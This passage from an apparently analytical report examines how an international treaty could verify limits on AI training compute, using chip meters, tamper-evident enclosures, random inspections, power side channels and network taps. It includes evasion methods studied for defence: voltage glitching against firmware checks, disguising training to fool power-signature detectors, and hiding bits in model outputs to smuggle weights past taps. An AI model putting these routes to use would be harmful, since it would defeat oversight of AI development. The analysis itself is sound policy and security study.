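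A state can keep a much larger operation secret than a private operator can. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* envisages covert operations with hundreds of specialists. A state can also study its chips for years without supervision, and it may have helped to design or manufacture them.

A meter can be useful only against a state that still wants to appear compliant, so the operator's willingness to be caught matters as much as its skill. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert adversaries, who will spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open ones, who don't care about discovery. A covert state has to leave its chips looking intact and keep sending plausible readings, while an openly defiant state can expel the inspectors and carry on training. Even a perfect meter would not stop the defiant state, because a meter only measures. Stopping it would take a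 mechanism that disables the chips, such as Petrie's licences, and that mechanism would have to withstand thousands of experts who had no need to hide their work.

### What trusted execution environments leave out

Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a trusted execution environment. Chip makers designed these environments mainly for cloud customers who don't trust the other software on a rented machine, and they assumed that nobody would take the hardware apart.

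Under a treaty, the state being monitored owns the building, the machine and the chip. Ansari notes that sophisticated physical attacks are generally out of scope for confidential computing, and cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack. Researchers have also repeatedly broken the protections of SGX, Intel's best-known trusted execution environment.

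Monotonic counters and secure memory have a similar problem. O'Gara and colleagues point out that engineers built these parts for other purposes, and that a treaty would make them far more attractive targets. They recommend retesting each part against a state attacker. The existing parts would still be useful in a meter because they make software attacks harder and force a state to attempt riskier physical ones.

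### Enclosures that detect intrusion

O'Gara and colleagues define four levels of protection. Hardware is tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can alter it, and tamper-resistant if altering it takes more resources than some attackers have. It is tamper-evident if an inspector can quickly and cheaply notice an attack, and tamper-respondent if it reacts to one, for example by deleting its keys.

A tamper-respondent enclosure surrounds the chip with sensors. In one design, the walls contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical resistance changes if anyone breaks through. Another design sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in the reflections. The sensors need a battery to keep working when the chip is switched off or in transit. If they detect an intrusion, the security module erases the device key. The chip might still be able to calculate, but it could no longer sign readings,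 and the verifier would notice that they had stopped arriving.

The chip can also derive its key from the enclosure, using a physically unclonable function. Tiny manufacturing differences give every mesh slightly different electrical properties. At each start, the chip measures these properties and calculates the key from them, so it never has to store the key while the power is off. If someone has damaged the mesh, the measurements change and the chip gets the wrong key.

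This method needs no battery and reveals damage done while the power was off. But calculating the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds, so the method could be too slow to stop an attack on a running chip. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest using the mesh to produce the key at start-up and to detect intrusion after that. Every signed reading would then also be evidence that the enclosure was intact when the chip last started, and the daily reports would serve as a remote check on all 100,000 chips in the example fleet.

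A stronger response to tampering is to disable the chip permanently, for instance by burning fuses or applying a destructive voltage. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, this is necessary for binding promises about future use, but tamper-evidence is enough for verification. A meter that only reports therefore doesn't need to disable the chip.

Seals and cameras are simpler. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and most data centres have cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but defeating the seals on many chips under constant video surveillance would be harder. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) also suggests that chips log when they lose power and that operators explain each gap to inspectors.

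Little public evidence shows how well enclosures work. In April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. No public test shows how they would fare against a state.

### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Much of the research on hardware security concerns smart cards and other small chips that use little power, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the wall surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it, and every opening is a possible way in for an attacker. One solution is a sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

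Larger enclosures are easier to design, and could match the standard dimensions of a server rack. But the more chips an enclosure holds, the more often one of them fails. At the failure rate Meta reported, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a failure about every 29 days. If each failure permanently disabled a chip, the rack would lose around 40% of its chips in three years. However, a restart may fix some failures. The designers could also include spare chips, or let technicians open the rack while inspectors watch.

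False alarms are a problem at this scale even if they are rare for each chip. If each enclosure raised one false alarm per century, the example fleet would still have 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. If each alarm destroyed a chip worth about $31,000, the operator would lose $31 million a year and have to interrupt its training repeatedly. Erasing the chip's key instead would cost much less, since inspectors could examine the chip and give it a new key. But they would have to examine every such chip, or the operator could pass off real tampering as another false alarm.

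### Is tamper-evidence enough?

Ansari argues that a treaty doesn't need unbreakable chips. It can deter companies and other private groups just by making cheating cost more than complying. A state might be able to pay for an attack on one chip, but even a very capable state could not economically alter thousands of chips one by one. Inspections, close examination of sample chips, and inconsistencies in the chip registry could reveal an attempt to do so. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections and surveillance. These measures can't make it physically impossible for a state to divert material, but they create a serious risk of discovery.

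The claim about scale is convincing for high thresholds. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, a state would need to alter about 7,900 of the example fleet's chips. But to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need to alter only about 80, which a national laboratory might well be able to do.

The nuclear comparison is also weaker once inspectors have found a violation. A state can return diverted uranium if inspectors discover it in time, but if they discover an altered chip after the training has finished, the state may already have copied the model to other sites. Ansari acknowledges this difference and also notes that chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't find them.

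Tamper-evidence does not protect against a flaw that the operator can exploit through software. The same attack might work on every chip in the fleet and leave no physical trace. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using several chip designs so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Replacing chips regularly also helps, because attackers may have to start again with each generation.

Despite these weaknesses, tamper-evidence is a reasonable standard for a meter, because nobody can supply a chip that no state can alter. But inspections have to be frequent enough to find the evidence while training is still under way.

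### How many chips would inspectors have to examine?

Suppose the operator alters some of the example fleet's 100,000 chips so that their meters record nothing, then runs the altered chips at 40% utilisation. Assume also that inspectors choose chips at random and recognise every altered chip they inspect.

| Hidden work | Time taken | Altered chips needed | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
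|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 30 days | 97 | about 3,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP (post-training limit) | 1 year | 8 | about 31,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (main limit) | 30 days | 965 | about 310 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (main limit) | 1 year | 80 | about 3,700 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 year | about 7,900 | about 37 |

For the 30-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, just under 1% of the fleet is altered. Each inspected chip therefore has a 99.035% chance of being sound, and the chance of finding only sound chips in *n* inspections is about 0.99035ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at 310 inspections.

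The operator gains little by training more slowly. If inspectors examine 310 chips a month, they will examine about 3,700 in a year, which also gives them a 95% chance of finding one of the 80 chips in a year-long run. They may find the evidence before the model is finished. If they spread 310 inspections evenly over the 30-day run, they have a 78% chance of finding an altered chip by day 15. Enforcing the limit on post-training to the same standard would take about ten times as many inspections.

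These figures depend on inspectors recognising every altered chip. If they recognised only half, they would need about twice as many inspections. If the state could repair the seals perfectly, only a laboratory examination that destroys the chip would reveal the change. Destroying 310 chips a month would cost about $116 million a year, nearly 4% of the fleet's value. If the parties agreed to destroy only ten a month, the chance of finding at least one of the 965 altered chips would be about 9% in the first month. It would reach 69% after a year if the altered chips stayed in the fleet, but by then the model would have existed for 11 months.

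The operator also must not be able to remove altered chips before inspectors reach them. It might report them as lost or broken, so inspectors should examine any chip that leaves the fleet, and the verifier should treat missing chips as possible violations.

Because the threshold is fixed, the number of inspections needed grows with the total number of chips. If a state hid its 965 altered chips among the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, inspectors would need to examine about 63,000 a month. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect every chip frequently. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware in a data centre once, then return to check random samples and after repairs. The verifier could also request a challenge inspection of a particular site.

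According to Harack and colleagues, an inspector walking through a data centre would see the layout, the hardware and the connections, but is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive about the work. Inspectors visited much more sensitive sites under the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. States could reduce the risk further by keeping military equipment away from AI chips.

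### Who can trust the meter's maker?

Operators also have reasons to distrust the meter. A Chinese operator might suspect that an American-designed meter secretly reports what the operator's chips are doing, or contains a switch that could disable them in a crisis. It might also suspect that the meters in American data centres undercount training compute.

The Clipper chip shows how such suspicions can defeat a technology. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in the 1990s with a back door that would let authorized government agencies listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues report that concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. A meter could be rejected even if it had no back door. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a rival state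 would remember that history when its engineers examined an American meter.

If the meter and its security module were a small, separate part of the chip, the maker could publish their design without revealing the rest of the accelerator. Each state could then look for flaws in the design and take apart randomly chosen chips to check that they match it. Projects such as OpenTitan already publish designs for security chips. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that the many layers and tiny features of today's chips can make a hidden circuit harder to find. A skilled designer might also disguise a back door as an ordinary mistake. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour having rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another.

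States that can't cooperate so closely could each build their own version. Aarne and Petrie describe chips with two security processors, one from each bloc, that lock the chip if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also make one of two nested enclosures. As an example, Aarne and Petrie say this duplication might raise overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

It would be safer for each chip to have two meters and keep working when they disagree. If a disagreement locked the chip, either bloc could disable the other's chips by making its own meter give a wrong count. The verifier would provisionally use the higher count, and inspectors could run a matrix multiplication of known size to find out which meter was wrong.

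The factory also needs monitoring. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because one change during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Sampling is then easy because every chip contains the change, but recognising the change is difficult.

If a saboteur altered only some of the chips, sampling would matter more. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing one in every 1,000 finished chips. If 1,000 chips have been altered, this gives a 63% chance of testing at least one altered chip. Testing three in every 1,000 would raise the chance to 95%. But if only 80 chips have been altered, enough for the year-long run, testing one in every 1,000 gives a less than 8% chance.

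Aarne and Petrie also propose distributing finished chips at random, so that a saboteur couldn't direct the altered ones to a particular buyer. A state that bought a tenth of the output would receive only about 100 of the 1,000 altered chips, and would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with them. The other 900 would go to buyers who might discover the change.

### Approving firmware updates

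A firmware update can introduce a back door long after the factory tests, which is another reason to require several signatures on each one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a version in which the chip stores the public keys of *n* parties and installs an update only if at least *k* of them have signed it.

Suppose there are five parties and a firmware update needs three signatures. Two could be dishonest, or have their keys stolen, without putting the meter at risk. But three allies could approve firmware that undercounted the compute on their own chips. Requiring all five signatures would prevent that, but would also let any party block the repair of a flaw it was secretly exploiting. In a treaty between two blocs, the number of signatures therefore matters less than having at least one from each side.

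A small change to a setting might need only a simple majority, while replacing all the firmware might need a larger one. Updates that change the approval rule itself should face the strictest requirement.

The chip doesn't have to install new firmware automatically, because the firmware hash in each reading lets the verifier reject versions with known flaws. Operators would then have time to examine an update before installing it.

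### Chips without a meter

A state that can't defeat the enclosure can instead use chips without meters, which manufacturers are producing in growing numbers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work on chips with built-in monitoring hardware until they displace other chips in frontier AI development.

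Under a fixed threshold, the danger would last longer than that. Older chips may be useless for building the world's most capable model, but they can still perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If they are a third as fast as the example fleet's chips, a 30-day run needs about 2,900 of them instead of 965. The treaty would therefore have to track old chips until they were destroyed.

Even small gaps in the chip register would matter at this threshold. A register that missed 0.01% of the world's frontier AI chips would omit about 2,000, and just 965 chips like those in the example fleet could reach the threshold in 30 days. Spending heavily on better enclosures makes little sense as long as a state can obtain 1,000 unregistered chips more easily than it can alter 1,000 sealed ones.

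Aarne and Petrie would register chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' equipment, and inspect each at random. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number installed, stored or destroyed. They would also check that the factories weren't making chips without meters and that operators weren't gathering old chips into powerful clusters.

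A cautious verifier would treat registered chips without a meter like chips that fail to report, and assume they run at peak speed. At that speed, 1,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. An operator that wanted to keep such chips would have to store them under seal or run them where inspectors could monitor them continuously.

Finding secret chips would largely be a job for intelligence agencies. They could look for unexplained buildings in satellite images, investigate suspected front companies and notice when AI researchers suddenly change their habits. Large data centres are hard to hide, but 965 chips drawing about a kilowatt each need only around one megawatt, which an ordinary industrial site might use. A state that found a violation might hesitate to reveal it, because the evidence could expose its sources.

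The parties would have to decide which chips belong in the inventory. Aarne and Petrie think a treaty could probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which would spare inspectors from tracking ordinary people's computers. But O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting such cards for AI work in data centres. The parties would need to review any exemption regularly, and might have to register converted cards even if they exempted unmodified ones.

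## Could such a meter be built, and what could be used before it exists?

Engineers could probably build a secure meter from known parts, but it would take years to get it into most AI chips. Ansari compares three designs. One spreads thousands of small locks through the chip, another puts a guarantee processor and the accelerator together in a protected enclosure, and the third adapts the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari also cites Barnett and colleagues, who rated on-chip mechanisms low on technological readiness because no functional prototypes existed.

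| Design | Could it report a total? | Could it stop a run? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of security blocks | Not as published | Yes | Chips stop without regular licences |
| Guarantee processor | Yes | Yes | A single device to defeat |
| Adapted performance counters | Yes | Only with added logic | Firmware gives access to the counters |

### Thousands of small locks

In Petrie's 2025 design, each security block controls a small function that the chip needs to work, such as routing data between its parts. The block performs this function only while it has allowance left from a signed licence. To use a chip without licences, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Laboratories can edit a chip's wiring with a focused beam of ions, but the features of current AI chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve, and each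 chip would need thousands of edits.

The blocks would take up little space on the chip. Most of each block is the circuit that checks a licence's signature, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. So 10,000 blocks would need 4 × 10⁸ transistors, or 0.5% of the 8 × 10¹⁰ in an H100.

Ansari lists this design under metering, but Petrie proposed it as an off-switch. The blocks count down an allowance and keep no running total. They hold only the public key that checks licences, so an attacker has no secret key to steal, but the blocks also can't sign a reading. To turn them into a meter, designers would have to add a device key and memory that survives a power cut. They would also have to choose carefully which jobs the blocks control, since a block that routes data would presumably count packets rather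 than FLOP.

A treaty could still limit compute by limiting licences. But Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with about a billion dollars from using more than 10,000 chips without authorisation, and he treats stopping a state as a more ambitious goal. Under the draft treaty, 965 of the example fleet's chips would be enough to break the main limit in a month.

### A guarantee processor or adapted counters

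A guarantee processor is easier to protect, because everything that needs protection is in one place. Ansari's main concern is that an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much passing all of a chip's data through another processor would slow the chip.

The guarantee processor also needs a trustworthy count from the accelerator, which neither today's performance counters nor a power estimate can give. To get an exact count, the chip maker would have to build a protected counting circuit into the accelerator.

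Adapting the existing counters would need the least new circuitry. Ansari cites a RAND proposal to add logic that sets a maximum count according to the chip's licence. Ansari considers this good enough for domestic rules when cloud companies cooperate, but would use guarantee processors for treaties. The saving in circuitry would shrink if designers tried to make adapted counters strong enough for a treaty, because they would be designing a new chip that blocks firmware access, saves the count through power cuts and can sign it.

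### Stopping a run at a limit

A meter only reports a chip's computation, whereas a FLOP cap stops the chip when the count reaches a limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes caps that chip makers could build into new chips or add to existing ones as a separate module. An international body would set the limit and certify the hardware.

A simple cap on each chip would not work well at the draft treaty's threshold. If the example fleet shares 10²⁴ FLOP equally, each chip gets 10¹⁹, which it uses up in seven hours at 40% utilisation. A chip that only answered users' requests would therefore stop several times a day. If the cap were high enough to avoid this, the operator could train a forbidden model across many chips without any chip reaching its cap. The proposal acknowledges that operators could evade caps this way. A workable cap would have to apply to each training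 run, which requires something like the FLOP log that travels with the data.

Slowing a chip down is less drastic than stopping it, but may not be enough. Under one licensing scheme in the RAND report, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the example fleet would still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

Counting errors also do more harm under a cap. If a meter overcounts, the verifier can correct the record later, but a cap would already have interrupted permitted work. Because the threshold will change, somebody must be able to change the cap. Ansari expects the main objection to remote control of chips to be political. Some proposals would require several governments to agree, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

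### How long it would take and what it would cost

Ansari's timeline comes from a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. If the companies began in January 2027, the mechanisms would be in wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035.

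*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates 3.7 to 7.9 years, including one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs. With the same starting date, the new chips would displace older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Any time rival states spent agreeing on a joint design would add to this estimate.

Ansari warns that these delays are about as long as the period in which a few companies will still dominate advanced chip production. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips with features below 14 nanometres. Requiring a meter in every new chip is much easier while production is this concentrated.

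There is no reliable price for any of these designs. *Technical Options* roughly guesses that developers would accept paying an extra 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if political leaders strongly supported it. For the example fleet's $3 billion of chips, that would be $30–60 million, $150 million and $600 million respectively. These figures are targets for designers rather than estimates of what a meter would cost.

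### What could be added to chips already in use

A treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely on other methods for years. Some of them work with chips already in data centres.

Firmware is the quickest to change. Petrie argued in 2024 that chip makers could add licensing to existing chips within a year if the chips had firmware checks, protection against reverting to older firmware, and secure permanent memory. The H100 appears to have all three. There is a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers can unlock later. But only the manufacturer can sign new firmware, so its cooperation is essential. An attacker with physical access to the chip may also be able to make it accept unapproved firmware by disturbing its voltage at the moment it checks the signature.

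An added module needs less help from the chip maker. *Technical Options* suggests plugging a guarantee processor into a spare slot in the server. Each tray of Nvidia's NVL72 system, for example, has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use them all. The module might read the accelerator's memory directly, although Nvidia's confidential computing currently blocks other companies' devices from doing so. A skilled attacker might also feed the module false data. Engineers could instead replace the network card with one that checks traffic, since data for other servers already passes through it.

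An added module is easier to disconnect than a circuit inside the chip, so the module would need an enclosure around it and the accelerator. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites TamperSec, a company working on protection for AI hardware, as one source of such enclosures.

These additions could record which programs and data a chip received, limit how long it ran, or measure its power. None of them puts a new counter beside the arithmetic units, so the verifier would have to estimate the FLOP.

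### Measuring the supply current

A probe on the power cable doesn't depend on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply wires of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million measurements a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. A program using 30 features of the signal distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

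The clearest sign of training was the parameter update. The chip spends this step mostly waiting for memory, so its power briefly falls. Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to hide training in four ways and made another 680 recordings:

| Disguise | Detected without examples of any disguise | Detected after learning from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting each update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
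| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Training a few added parameters, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised the last figure to 98–100%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule so that it didn't mislabel any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings, but an operator's workloads may be more varied.

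The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The example fleet's seven-hour run to the draft treaty's limit would then take 10 to 23 hours, a delay that would hardly deter a determined state. The high detection rates therefore matter more than the slowdown. The disguise that is hardest to detect changes only a small part of an existing model, so it would be more useful for evading the limit on post-training than the limit on new models.

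All the recordings came from one chip, and the models had at most 21 billion parameters. Every training recording contained at least one complete parameter update, so a verifier would need longer recordings for a run that updated less often. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites newer H200 recordings in which short episodes of training are hidden in declared inference, a case closer to what an inspector would face.

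The probe can't replace a meter because it responds only to rapid changes in current, not to average power. A verifier therefore can't use it to calculate energy, let alone FLOP. Even a perfect record of energy would leave the large uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues found. Each probe would also need protection from the operator, and probably constant monitoring on site.

Radio and magnetic emissions from a chip carry similar information, and a verifier could pick them up without clamping a sensor around a cable. Researchers have used magnetic leakage to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining, and physical signals from chips to work out the structure and parameters of neural networks. Operators would therefore have good reason to object to a rival's antenna in their data centre. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only the supply current, so their detection rates don't apply to emissions picked up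 at a distance.

### Network taps and repeated work

Another approach is to record what enters and leaves a data centre, and to treat the AI chips themselves as untrusted. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how such taps could support a complete verification system:

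1. The gateway removes hidden messages from the traffic. It overwrites spare fields in each packet, using random numbers that both parties help to choose, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry a signal.
2. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator the same signal, so it can check that nothing else is leaving.
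3. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what each part was.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The operator supplies the matching data to an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three small clusters repeat the declared work. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. A verdict leaves the room only if they all agree.

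The parties never have to trust the same chip, though they must trust some optical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres. These parts contain no logic and are much easier to inspect than a chip.

Cankaya thinks researchers should give low priority to building AI chips that rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Other researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without altering the chip's visible layout. Baker and colleagues see a case for separate verification hardware, because when one chip both does the work and verifies it, better security may delay the chip's release or make it run slower.

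These arguments count against every design that puts the meter inside the accelerator. But a meter would detect work whose results stay inside the data centre, which the taps miss. An operator could train a forbidden model there and then try to smuggle it out in ordinary traffic.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator might be able to hide about 0.1 bits in each token of a language model's answers, even under careful checking, because repeated calculations don't always match exactly. If each of the example fleet's chips produced 2,000 tokens per second, the operator could send out 20 million hidden bits per second, enough to transfer a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in under four days. The remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that the verifier can reject any difference. Cankaya and colleagues report that this is already possible under fixed conditions, provided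 the operator records details such as how many requests the chip handled together.

They also say that taps need to be combined with checks on how much computing the chips do. A secure meter would suit this well because it would count work that never produced outside traffic. Until one exists, Cankaya proposes comparing the fleet's output with what its hardware should be able to produce.

Training is harder to monitor than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can often answer requests without exchanging much data with the rest of the data centre, so tapping the connections into and out of the group is enough. Monitoring a large training run requires either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the cluster's very fast internal connections. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether simple optical splitters work at those speeds.

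Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation of the gateway at about 39 million bits per second. A single fast connection carries 100 billion, around 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have cleaned traffic at that speed with a reprogrammed network switch, so the speed is a reasonable goal. The team expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They want the complete system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. For the example fleet, 10% would be $300 million. Nobody has yet tested these targets in a real data centre.

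Cryptography might eventually replace the auditing room. A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the data. In one published system, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens, a calculation that takes the same chip less than a second to run. Proofs are therefore too slow to cover everything, but the overhead might be acceptable for a small random sample.

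### Is total FLOP too coarse?

Cankaya's objection to a meter goes beyond the difficulty of building one. He expects that total training FLOP, or the division between training and inference, would not be enough to expose covert AI development. He lists rules that a treaty might contain:

- developers must keep a model's written reasoning readable to people;
- they must register models during and after training;
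- they may use only approved models;
- nobody may use a model for certain purposes, such as fraud or helping unauthorised users make weapons.

A meter could not check any of these directly. A developer could stay at half the draft treaty's limit and still train a model whose reasoning nobody could read. A meter also could not distinguish an approved model from an unapproved one that used the same amount of arithmetic. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every forward pass, so inspectors could later check it against whatever rules the parties had agreed on.

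That argument is convincing for the rules he lists, but enforcing a treaty limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on training requires a total. Repeating random samples can't show how much work the operator left out. The best evidence of that would be a count of everything the chips did.

A total also reveals much less than a record of every forward pass, even one that stays inside the operator's data centre. States that agree only on a compute limit may not want to build a system that can examine every use of their models. Cankaya asks readers whether his requirement attempts too much. That depends on the treaty. States could start with a meter if the treaty sets only a numerical threshold, but a treaty that regulates how people use models would also require records of individual workloads.

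### What governments have done so far

In April 2026, Ansari described international proposals for compute governance as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. The proposals generally depended on tools that were not yet ready, including on-chip meters. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing models before release, but only when developers agreed.

Governments have taken more interest in hardware. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the reports on guarantee processors. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, asked for comments on a proposal to limit how fast chips could exchange data outside an approved group, with a limit of one gigabyte per second under discussion. Newer training methods that need less communication have since weakened the case for such a limit.

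Cankaya and colleagues quote a May 2025 interview in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he didn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause as well.
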